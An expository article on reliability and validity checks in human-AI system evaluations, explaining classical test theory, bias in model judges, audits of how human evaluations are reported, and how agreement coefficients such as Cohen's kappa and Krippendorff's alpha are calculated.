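# Reliability and validity checks in the evaluation of human-AI systems

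## Reliability, validity and the kinds of measurement in a human-AI study

Reliability and validity are the two basic properties researchers look for in a measurement. A measurement is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when someone repeats it under conditions that differ only in ways that should not affect the result. It is valid to the degree that evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of what the researchers set out to measure. What they set out to measure is called the construct, and it is usually something nobody can observe directly, such as trust or coherence. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) describe reliability as whether a measure produces the same answer and validity as whether it produces the correct one.

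Reliability and validity are ideas from educational and psychological testing that now matter in evaluating human-AI systems. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting such evaluations, defines a human-AI system as an AI model, a user interface, and the logic that turns user input into model input. Because people are part of how the system works, testing only the model's output misses how that output affects them. Studies therefore tend to combine several kinds of measurement.

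### One writing assistant, four measurements

In a hypothetical study, the developers of an AI assistant that redrafts emails and essays want to know whether their new version is better than the old one, so they evaluate both in four ways. Three raters score the quality of a sample of texts from 1 to 7. Sixty users work with the assistant for a week and then fill in a questionnaire, several items of which form a scale of perceived usefulness. Two researchers interview twenty of those users and code the transcripts by labelling passages with short descriptions such as "loss of own voice". Finally, a model judge (a language model that rates output) scores every text, because the developers cannot pay people to read them all.

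*WRAVAL* (2026), a framework for testing writing assistants, used a model judge to grade rewrites on accuracy, completeness, coherence and conciseness, and had the team's colleagues score them from 0 ("This is not a rewrite") to 3 ("I can use this rewrite as is"). *iRULER* (2026), a study of a tool for revising essays, used a model judge for essay quality because human ratings would have cost too much. It also collected user ratings from −3 to +3 and held short interviews. In the user study for *MindCopilot* (2026), a co-writing assistant, thirty people answered questions about workload, usefulness, customization and adaptability.

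"The same result again" means something different in each case:

| Measurement | What changes on the repeat | What should stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters score texts | Another rater reads the text | The text's score |
| Users fill in a questionnaire | Another item on usefulness, or the same items on another day | How useful the user finds the assistant |
| Researchers code interviews | Another researcher codes the transcript, or the same one does so weeks later | The labels on each passage |
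| A model judge scores texts | Another run, another wording of the prompt, or another model | The text's score |

A study can pass one of these checks and fail a related one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that model judges running at temperature 1.0, a setting that leaves considerable randomness in their output, agreed with themselves 86% of the time in repeated trials. Different judge models agreed with one another 76% of the time. Developers who only rerun their own judge don't measure this agreement between models.

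Repeatability is sometimes the wrong standard for interview coding. McDonald and colleagues argue that agreement statistics make little sense where researchers develop the codes during the analysis, or where only the person who did the fieldwork can interpret the notes. The statistics make sense when the aim is a quantitative result. If the two researchers plan to report that twelve of twenty users complained of losing their own voice, a second coder should also count roughly twelve. If they only want to find out what kinds of complaint exist, they need much less agreement between coders.

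### True score and error

Classical test theory gives all these repeats a common mathematics. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in historical Perspective*, dates its beginning to an article that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. The theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The error averages zero over repetitions and does not correlate with the true score. Traub singles out one further assumption as crucial, namely that the error in one measurement is independent of the error in any other. Reliability is then the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences between the units, or between the users:

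reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Nobody can observe T or E separately. But two measurements of the same units share T and differ only in E, so their correlation estimates the ratio. The estimate holds if the true scores do not change and the error is equally large both times. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to automatic metrics that give varying scores to the same text.

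Suppose, for example, that the quality of the assistant's texts has a variance of 1.0 and a single rater's error has a variance of 0.5. Reliability is 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67, and a typical error is √0.5, about 0.7 of a point. Now suppose the same raters score a batch of texts that differ less in quality, with a true variance of 0.25. Their error variance is still 0.5, but reliability drops to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

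A reliability figure depends on both the raters and the texts they rate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that errs on 4.72% of its verdicts and varied only how much the responses differed. This moved a standard coefficient of internal consistency from 0.01 to 0.68.

According to *Position* (2025), most AI evaluations assume the true-score model without stating it. They treat each response as an unbiased but noisy measurement of what a system can do. The lack of bias is the part of this assumption most likely to fail.

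### Reliable and wrong

Random error fluctuates from one measurement to the next and cancels out over many, while systematic error persists. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a language exam whose marking guide rewards specialized knowledge of some subject. Candidates without that knowledge lose marks however well they know the language, and would lose them again on a resit.

*Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from Unofficial Google Data Science, uses the example of a bathroom scale. If the scale is off by the same five pounds every morning, its readings are consistent, and the average of thirty weighings is precise but still five pounds off. Using the readings to measure height would be a different problem, because even a flawless scale measures only weight.

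Repeating a measurement does not reveal an error that is the same every time. The true-score model counts such an error as part of the true score T, because T is the average over many repetitions of the measurement, including any bias. A bias shared by all raters can therefore raise reliability. Suppose quality contributes a variance of 1.0 and random error contributes 0.5, so that reliability is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5), or 0.67. If all the raters also give extra credit to longer texts, and this habit adds a variance of 0.5 unrelated to quality, reliability rises to (1.0 + 0.5) / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75, while the share of variance due to quality falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

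Some model judges are reliable but biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluated 21 judges and found two in production use that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but a severe position bias, meaning that their verdicts depended on the order in which they received the two answers. Zhu's test on real verdicts used Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked short answers against lists of ten required elements. Its totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals but were too high by almost half an element per answer, because it credited 10.4% of the absent elements and missed only 0.1% of those present. A constant offset does not affect a correlation. It may do no harm when ranking texts, but if the developers release every text that scores above a set mark, too many will pass.

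### What averaging can repair

Random error does yield to repetition. If k raters score each text and their errors are independent, the mean of their scores keeps all of the true variance, while the error variance falls to var(E) / k. Substituting that into the reliability ratio gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the reliability of a single measurement:

reliability of the mean of k measurements = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

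If one rater has a reliability of 0.67, the combined ratings of two such raters have a reliability of 0.80, rising to 0.86 with three raters, 0.91 with five and 0.95 with ten. Most of the gain comes from the first few added raters. The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives these figures, also applies to adding questionnaire items or days of measurement.

Textbooks usually say that the Spearman–Brown formula requires parallel measurements, which have the same true score and equally large errors. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, showed that this condition is stricter than necessary. When researchers draw items at random from a large pool, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives, even if the items measure several different things. For short questionnaires that mix constructs, however, the formula can predict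 too high a reliability.

The proof does require uncorrelated errors, and model judges often violate that requirement. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and concluded that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. When errors correlate at c, k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)·c) independent judges, which here is 10 / 2.89. At that correlation, adding more judges can never raise the figure above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) similarly reports that judges tended to disagree with the human verdict on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five did no better than the best single judge. Human raters who all learned from the same faulty instructions would also make correlated errors.

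### How noise weakens correlations

The developers will probably want to know whether the texts that raters like are also the ones users find useful. Random error in either measure makes that relationship look weaker than it is, by an amount that the attenuation formula gives:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the ratings and 0.6 for the questionnaire, the study will find a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or 0.32. Quality will then appear to account for a tenth of the variance in usefulness, when the real share is a quarter. Low reliability puts a ceiling on validity because, even if the two constructs were identical, the observed correlation could not exceed 0.65.

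Dividing the observed correlation by the square root undoes the shrinkage. This correction was controversial as soon as Spearman proposed it. According to Traub, Spearman used it to raise the statistician Karl Pearson's estimate of the correlation between brothers' mental traits from 0.5 to 0.8. Pearson replied in print that the formula was "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations above 1. Spearman attributed these to sampling error and advised setting them to 1.

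William Brown, of the Spearman-Brown formula, made the more serious objection that measurement errors are not really random and can be linked to each other. Spearman conceded that this could happen, for instance if a person was ill while taking both tests, and replied that the investigator should then design a better experiment. The problem arises easily with questionnaires. A user in a bad mood who marks the assistant down on both usefulness and trust in the same sitting makes two linked errors, which push the observed correlation up. Correcting for attenuation then inflates it further.

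The correction also increases the uncertainty. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error for the corrected correlation. With about a hundred users, the observed correlation of 0.32 has a standard error of roughly 0.09. The corrected value of 0.50 has a standard error of at least 0.14, and uncertainty about the two reliabilities adds to that.

### Comparing two versions

Random error widens the spread of scores around the means of the old and new versions, which makes the gap between those means harder to tell from chance. On average, it does not change the gap itself. The standardized difference, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With one rater whose reliability is 0.67, a true advantage of 0.40 standard deviations appears as 0.33.

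Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, calculated how many participants a study needs at different levels of reliability. To detect a true difference of 0.80 standard deviations with 80% probability, a study needs 42 people if its measure is perfectly reliable and 388 if the reliability is 0.10. Ellis concludes that any reliability above zero is enough to decide whether a difference exists, provided the study can recruit enough people, and that the customary minimum of 0.70 or 0.80 has little justification for this purpose. Ellis instead proposes a standard based on the share of the session the measure takes up. If a questionnaire takes ten minutes of a one-hour session, the most efficient reliability is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. If the reliability is lower, the developers should lengthen the questionnaire; if it is higher, they should shorten it and recruit more users.

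Systematic error is worse than random error because a larger sample does not reduce it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyses a model judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts on two systems. In the benign case, the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose 60% of the old version's texts and 70% of the new version's are acceptable, and the judge passes 95% of acceptable texts and 10% of unacceptable ones. The measured pass rates will be 61% and 69.5%, a difference of 8.5 points instead of ten. Dividing that difference by 0.85 (0.95 − 0.10) gives the true improvement.

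Suppose instead that 60% of each version's texts are acceptable, but the new version writes longer and more confident prose, and the judge passes 30% of its unacceptable texts. The reported rates are 61% and 69%, almost the same as before, although the new version is no better. With 100 texts from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points and the developers might well dismiss the result as chance, but with 10,000 it is 0.7 points and the false improvement looks beyond doubt. To tell a real improvement from a false one, the developers need people to label a sample of texts from both versions, so that they can estimate the judge's errors on each version separately.

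## Which checks published evaluations report

The developers of a writing assistant could check their raters, questionnaire, interview coding and model judge, but in published work researchers mostly check only the raters. The most direct evidence on human-AI systems comes from Ma and colleagues' review, which used their SPHERE template. Several larger audits cover natural language processing (NLP), where people often rate a model's text without using the system.

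### The SPHERE review

Researchers use a SPHERE card to record what they evaluated, how they did it, who took part, how long it lasted and how they validated the evaluation. The validation part has one entry for reliability and one for validity. Ma and colleagues used the card to code 39 papers from January 2022 to September 2024, each introducing a system built on a large language model. Of these, 21 were from human-computer interaction (HCI) venues and 18 from NLP venues.

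Researchers who checked reliability nearly always measured agreement between raters. One paper reported Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how strongly a questionnaire's items vary together. No paper reported test-retest reliability, which requires asking the same people again later, or split-half reliability, which compares scores from two halves of the items or raters. In the appendix, about 14 of the 39 papers have a tick for reliability, about nine have one for validity, and roughly half have neither.

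A tick means that researchers ran a check, whatever the result. Ma and colleagues filled in a sample card for LearnLM-Tutor, a tutoring model. Its developers had about 60 teaching experts rate about 1,500 conversation turns per model, with at least three experts rating each turn. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.3. The developers compared the models using the majority vote for each turn.

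User samples were small, with only five of the 39 papers reporting more than 30 participants. A study that splits 30 people between two versions of a system can reliably detect only a very large difference, though a study can use fewer people if each person tries both versions.

The review also distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which tests a system against set criteria, from extrinsic evaluation, which tests what happens when people use it for something. Twenty of the 21 HCI papers had an extrinsic evaluation, compared with ten of the 18 NLP papers. Across both groups, 25 papers had a quantitative extrinsic evaluation, and eight of those reported only users' Likert ratings (answers on a range such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"). For the writing assistant, that would mean asking users whether it saved them time without timing them. Other teams also analysed logs of clicks and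 the length of what users typed. Only two teams studied their system in everyday use, one for three days and the other for more than six months.

As evidence of validity, researchers offered three kinds of thing:

- randomized controlled experiments
- counterbalancing, in which half the participants try one version first and half try the other first
- questionnaires that other researchers had already validated, such as the System Usability Scale and the NASA Task Load Index, a measure of workload

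Randomization and counterbalancing protect the comparison between versions. If every user tried the old assistant first, practice alone might make the new one look better. But neither technique shows that a questionnaire about usefulness measures usefulness. An established questionnaire offers better evidence of this because someone has tested it, though usually on a different kind of system. For questionnaires that a team writes itself, Ma and colleagues recommend factor analysis, a statistical check on which items belong together. They don't report any paper that used it.

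### How much weight the counts can bear

Thirty-nine papers is a small sample. If 7% of all papers of this kind reported a test-retest check, a random sample of 39 would include no such paper about 6% of the time. The five papers with more than 30 participants make up 13% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%. Both calculations assume random sampling, but Ma and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for certain keywords in two families of venues. They note that their search left out medical journals and conferences on AI in education, where practices may differ.

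The coding also has some weaknesses. Six authors first coded the same two papers independently, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69, discussed their disagreements and then divided up the rest. The card has 18 yes-or-no codes, so each coder made 36 decisions on those two papers, and only four concerned reliability or validity. The coders gave credit only for checks that a paper explicitly mentioned, so a team that calculated Cronbach's alpha but left it out for lack of space would be coded as not having calculated it.

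The count for Cronbach's alpha needs the most care, because the coefficient applies only where several items combine into one scale. In a study of AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles to journalists, participants gave a single rating each for helpfulness, pursuable angles and mental demand, so Cronbach's alpha doesn't apply. The developers of AXNav, an accessibility-testing tool, asked three questions about usefulness, and Ma and colleagues use it as an example of where to check internal consistency. Ma and colleagues' appendix doesn't record which papers had multi-item scales. Only one of the 39 papers reported the coefficient, but the number that could have done so might be five or thirty, so it would be wrong to say that the other 38 failed to run a necessary check.

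The absence of test-retest checks is harder to excuse, because any study with raters can give some of them the same texts again a week later. Retesting users is less straightforward, because their opinion of a system may really change as they learn to use it.

### What raters had to judge

To interpret a rating, a reader needs to know what question the rater answered. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 578 papers from the main conferences on language generation between 2000 and 2019. They found 165 with a human evaluation and split these into 478 evaluations of a single criterion, such as fluency or clarity. The papers didn't define the criterion in 279 of these evaluations (58%), didn't give the wording of the question or prompt in 311 (65%), and didn't name the criterion in 98 (21%).

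The name of a criterion was a poor guide to what a paper measured. The papers used 204 names, which Howcroft and colleagues reduced to 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" alone covered 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and how human the text seemed. If one team reports that its assistant writes more fluently than another team's, the two teams may have measured different things.

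Fifty of the questions ask about two or more criteria at once, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Two raters who see the same strengths and faults can then give different scores because one cares more about grammar. Agreement will be low, and more training for the raters won't help much unless the question changes.

Howcroft and colleagues agreed poorly on which criterion an evaluation actually measured. When nine of them coded a set of test papers alone, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12. Working in pairs raised it to 0.19. They attribute the low agreement partly to missing information in the papers and partly to the difficulty of matching one name to several criteria. They revised their guidelines once more before the final coding but report no further agreement test, so the figure of 15 meanings for "fluency" is rough. The counts of missing definitions and prompts are probably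 more dependable, since a coder mostly has to check whether a sentence is there, but the agreement tests did not cover them.

### Whether another team could repeat the study

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. An evaluation is repeatable if another team could run it with the same design, and reproducible if doing so gives the same results or supports the same conclusions. Agreement between three raters in one study doesn't show what a new team would find if it repeated the study with new raters.

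One review started with papers published from 2018 to 2022 in a leading NLP conference and a leading journal. The team excluded 15 whose evaluations would have cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, lasted too long or needed specialists such as doctors, along with many more that contained no new human evaluation. Of the 116 that remained, about 5% had enough public information to fill in a description of the experiment. For the others, the team emailed each remaining paper's first author up to three times and tried co-authors where necessary. It eventually had the requested details for 20 papers, or 17%, which the review's abstract rounds up to about 20%. Eight of the 28 experiments in those papers still had at least one unclear property.

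As a check, Belz and colleagues drew 20 papers at random from a wider set of 631 and looked for the texts that raters saw and the form they filled in. They found both for one paper (5%). That result alone is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 25%. If the original 116 papers are typical, they narrow the range to roughly 2% to 11%. "About 5%" is a reasonable summary, and the true rate is low anywhere in that range.

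Papers in the random sample also often left out details about their raters. The 20 papers contained 26 experiments, and the dataset and language were clear for all of them. The number of participants was clear for 14. It was clear for three whether the raters had received instructions beyond the basics, and for one whether they had any training session. If a paper on the writing assistant study had these gaps, a team trying to repeat the study would know which emails to use but might have to guess how many people rated them and what those people thought a score of 5 meant.

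While preparing to repeat experiments for which they had full information, Belz and colleagues found reporting mistakes, errors in scripts and cases where researchers had intervened by hand in a live experiment. Some of these flaws were serious enough to make them doubt whether anyone should repeat the experiment.

### What happened when teams tried

Belz and colleagues also collected the results of six reproductions. To compare an original score with a repeated one, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, with a correction for small samples:

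coefficient of variation = 100 × standard deviation / mean

If raters gave the writing assistant an average of 4.0 in the original study and 3.6 in the repeat, the mean would be 3.8 and the standard deviation 0.28, so the coefficient would be 7.4 before the correction. In the real reproductions, the coefficient was about 6 for a simple task with two labels and mostly between 12 and 40 for ratings of qualities such as clarity or grammar. It reached 72 for ratings of how strongly raters preferred one text to another.

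Scores can change without changing the conclusion. If the old assistant drops from 4.0 to 3.6 and the new one from 4.6 to 4.2, the new one is still 0.6 ahead. Whether the systems stay in the same order is therefore the more important test. Five of the six reproductions compared several systems, and none of the five preserved the original order on every measure.

Results for individual measures are more mixed. In 13 comparisons between the original and the repeat, the order of the systems was identical in three and completely reversed in three. In the other seven, the rank correlation ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7. The reversals are less serious than they look, since both the ranks and the scores in those cases correlate at exactly −1, which suggests that the study compared only two systems and a single swap reversed the order. However, the developers of the writing assistant also want to compare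 just two systems, which are versions of one product.

Later attempts have had similar problems. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, tried to repeat an evaluation of how fluently a language model continued a text and could not reproduce the original results. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one of the systems' responses. The failure is difficult to interpret because the researchers had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants or their individual answers. The new raters may have had different preferences, the procedure may have differed in an undocumented way, or the original result may have been due to chance. With the individual answers, the researchers could at least have checked how much the original raters disagreed.

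*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth round of a series in which teams repeat published evaluations. This round was the first to add "sanity-check" evaluations by language models. If a model judge's ranking matches the original, that is weaker evidence than a matching ranking from new human raters, because the model and the original raters may share a bias.

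### Forms for recording the details

Most of the missing information is easy to record during a study but hard to recover years later. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) provides a form for recording it. The form has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 for each quality criterion, so a study of fluency, accuracy and tone would require 80 answers. Researchers can complete it in advance, as a public record of their plan, or afterwards, for the archive.

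The questions about criteria address the confusion over names. For each criterion, researchers state whether it concerns the form of the text, its content or both, and whether raters judge the text by itself, against the input or against an outside source. They also copy in the definition that raters saw. If the answers differ between two studies of "fluency", readers can tell that the studies did not measure the same thing.

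Early users found the form mostly straightforward but a lot of work. They had particular difficulty with a question about statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real difference. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that the effort mainly helps later researchers, and that people will tend to avoid it unless a conference requires it. They planned a shorter version that would halve the work.

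SPHERE is much quicker to complete. Ma and colleagues tested it by asking two PhD students to plan a replication of a study from outside their field, first from the paper alone and then with the card as well. One student's first plan left out the automated evaluation and a case study, and the second plan included both. That is encouraging, but two students are too few to show how much the card helps, and another look at the paper might have improved the second plan anyway.

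### Whether reporting has improved

Two audits from June 2026 bring the record up to 2025, at least for NLP. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published since 2018. On a test set of 41 papers, the model's answers agreed with the final human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 against 0.59). Each task then received a score:

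reporting score = details reported / details that apply to the task

A paper that reports 8 of the 16 details that apply to it scores 0.5. It doesn't lose points for omitting agreement between raters if its task has only one rater.

The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. It rose modestly in 2022, when the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist for responsible research, and has risen more slowly since then. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist brought a substantial immediate improvement. The growing number of model evaluations, which report less than papers that create datasets, can't fully explain the slowdown, because the scores for both kinds of work levelled off at about the same time. The analysis uses eight yearly averages, too few to be confident about the change of pace, though the general rise since 2018 is clearer.

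Compared with researchers doing the other kind of work, those who use people to judge a model's output more often leave out how they recruited the judges, what they paid them, whether they trained them and how they controlled quality. This gap persisted throughout the period and is the more worrying result for anyone evaluating a system.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined human evaluations of longer generated texts. They coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand against 20 reporting criteria, giving credit for any information at all. They expected most studies to meet 15 or 16 criteria, but the median paper met seven. Nearly all papers named what they evaluated, and 77% gave the number of raters, most commonly three. Only 46% reported a figure for agreement between raters, or 51% of those with more than one rater. About 10% gave a standard error,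 standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings, and none used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

Reported figures are not always dependable. In their methods section, Mei and colleagues report their own agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81%, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected coefficient) of 0.51. Later, in a model paragraph meant to show other researchers how to report such figures, they give the same agreement as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54. The difference hardly affects their findings, but either version would fully satisfy a reporting checklist.

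It is tempting to line up the audits and read off a trend. The figures for instructions to raters show why that doesn't work:

| Audit | Papers from | What counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Howcroft and colleagues | 2000–2019 | The wording of the question or prompt | 35% of evaluations |
| Belz and colleagues (2023), random sample | 2018–2022 | Whether raters received instructions beyond the basics | 12% of experiments |
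| Kunilovskaya and colleagues | 2018–2025 | Guidelines that readers can consult, as in an appendix or a link | 34% of tasks |
| Mei and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Any description of the task and instructions | 52% of papers |

The 52% comes from the most recent papers, but also from the most lenient rule. Comparisons over time are safer within a single audit. Mei and colleagues used a language model to code 1,891 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that reporting stayed at about the same level. The use of model judges did change, and they appear in half of the papers the team coded by hand. Researchers increasingly use human ratings to test how well those judges perform, but the papers that do so showed no obvious improvement in how they report the human ratings. Mei and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Awasthi and colleagues as evidence that human evaluations in healthcare lack standard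 procedures too.

Reporting in NLP has improved since 2018, but slowly at best in the last few years. The two 2026 audits can't show whether researchers now use a wider range of checks. They don't cover HCI venues, where most of the questionnaires are, and they include agreement between raters but not internal consistency or giving the same rater the same texts twice. For these last two checks, the best available count for human-AI systems is still the SPHERE review of 39 papers, the newest of which dates from September 2024.

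## How agreement between raters is calculated

Researchers report agreement between raters more often than any other reliability check. They can calculate it in many ways, and two common measures can give 0.37 and 0.93 for the same ratings. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for NLP researchers, bases the choice of measure on the kind of data, the number of raters, whether any ratings are missing and whether the measure needs to correct for chance.

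### Percent agreement

Suppose the developers of the writing assistant also want to know how often it produces unsafe answers. Two raters label the same 100 answers without consulting each other:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: safe | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of units to which both raters give the same label, here (92 + 2) / 100, or 94%. Two people who never read the answers could agree almost as often. If each labelled a random 5% of the answers unsafe, they would both choose "safe" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the answers and both choose "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, use the same proportions to show that an observed agreement of 90% can be slightly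 worse than chance.

Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Two raters who choose at random, using every label equally often, agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. A study with three labels can therefore report lower percentage agreement than a study with two, even if the raters in the three-label study were more careful.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually achieved:

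kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement comes from how often each rater used each label. Both raters in the example called 95% of the answers safe and 5% unsafe, so the expected agreement is 0.905, as calculated above. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or 0.37. The raters' agreement exceeded chance by 3.5 percentage points out of a possible 9.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

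Cohen's kappa suits two raters who apply unordered labels to the same units. For ordered ratings, weighted kappa counts close ratings as partial agreement. The weights can be linear or quadratic, and quadratic weights penalize large gaps more heavily. In the 2026 study *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters graded how easily people could get and run each model, and all their disagreements were one level apart. Quadratic weighting gave a kappa of 0.912, while the unweighted figure was lower because it treated every disagreement as equally bad.

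Cohen's formula uses each rater's own label frequencies, which oddly gives a higher coefficient than pooling them when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose that, of 100 answers, rater A calls five unsafe, and rater B calls the same five and another 15 unsafe. They agree on 85% of the answers. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77, so Cohen's kappa is 0.35. If the calculation instead uses their combined frequency, 12.5% unsafe, expected agreement rises to 0.78 and the coefficient falls to 0.31. Cohen's kappa is higher because its formula counts part of the disagreement as expected from raters with different habits.

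Artstein and Poesio recommend combined frequencies for measuring reliability. If most items will have only one rater, developers need to know how much the labels depend on who that rater is, including how strict they are. Artstein and Poesio consider Cohen's version useful for judging how far to trust the labels on which two raters agree. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both recommend buying a share, their agreement is more convincing than the same advice from two optimists. In practice, the two calculations usually give similar results, and the gap shrinks as researchers add raters.

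### Fleiss' kappa

With three raters, some will often agree on a unit while another does not. Fleiss' kappa handles this by counting pairs:

agreement on a unit = pairs of raters who agree / all pairs of raters

If two raters call an answer safe and the third calls it unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement on that answer is 0.33. The observed agreement is the average over all answers. The expected agreement is the sum of the squared label frequencies, with labels pooled over all raters. The rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

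With two raters, Fleiss' kappa reduces to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the raters' label frequencies, and not to Cohen's kappa, despite the name. Fleiss' kappa suits unordered labels where every unit has the same number of ratings. The raters can differ from one unit to the next because the calculation ignores who gave each rating.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed his coefficient for content analysis, in which researchers code texts in order to draw conclusions from them. It starts from disagreement:

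Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same unit. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the dataset, regardless of unit. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't.

In the example, the raters disagree on 6 of 100 answers, so the observed disagreement is 0.06. They gave 200 labels in total, 190 safe and 10 unsafe, and the chance that two labels drawn from those 200 differ is 2 × 190 × 10 / (200 × 199), or 0.0955. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.0955 = 0.372. This is slightly higher than kappa, which is 0.368, because alpha includes a small correction for sample size.

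For two raters with complete, unordered data, Krippendorff's alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, because alpha pools the raters' label frequencies, as Fleiss' kappa does. James describes the two as equivalent, but for the strict and lenient raters above, alpha is 0.32 and Cohen's kappa is 0.35.

Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha mainly because they can choose how to measure the distance between two ratings and can use data with missing ratings. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example in which four raters give 12 units values from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. The procedure excludes any unit with only one rating, because there is no other rating to compare it with. It weights the pairs of ratings in the remaining units so that each rating counts once, whether the unit has two ratings or four.

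The result depends on what the values mean:

| How the values are read | Distance between two ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unordered labels | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 | 0.743 |
| Ranks | Squared count of the ratings lying between the two ranks, with half of those at each end | 0.815 |
| Numbers with equal steps | Squared difference | 0.849 |

The raters' behaviour is the same in each row, but the coefficient rises down the table because three quarters of the disagreement is between neighbouring values, which counts as less serious once the calculation takes order into account. Artstein and Poesio warn that being free to choose the distance makes the coefficient hard to interpret when there is no natural distance, so a study should state which distance it used and ideally choose it before collecting the ratings.

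Interview coding often needs another kind of distance, because a passage can have several codes at once. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the example of three people labelling bias in news sentences with a list of 31 types. For one sentence, the first person chose two types that neither of the others chose. The average agreement across the 31 types was still 89%, because everyone left most types unused. Adding irrelevant codes to the list would raise the figure further. Researchers can avoid this by calculating agreement for each code separately, or by using a distance such as Jaccard's, which compares only the codes that at least one person chose.

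### Why a rare label lowers kappa

Suppose the two raters label a different set of 100 answers. They again disagree on six, three in each direction, but this time they agree that 47 are safe and 47 are unsafe. Percent agreement is still 94%, but expected agreement is now 0.50, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

| | Mostly safe answers | Half safe, half unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both safe / both unsafe / split | 92 / 2 / 6 | 47 / 47 / 6 |
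| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Expected agreement | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The raters could have been equally careful with both sets. If each rater independently mislabels about 3% of the safe answers and 3% of the unsafe ones, they will produce almost exactly the first table when 2% of the answers are actually unsafe, and the second when half are. About three of each rater's five "unsafe" labels in the first set would then be mistakes, compared with only one or two of 50 in the second.

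Artstein and Poesio argue that kappa is low for a good reason. Reliability requires raters to distinguish between labels, and when one label is very common, raters who label indiscriminately will still agree and will usually be right. Kappa is then close to the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the first table, that proportion is 2 out of 5, or 0.40, and the exact formula gives a value 0.03 lower.

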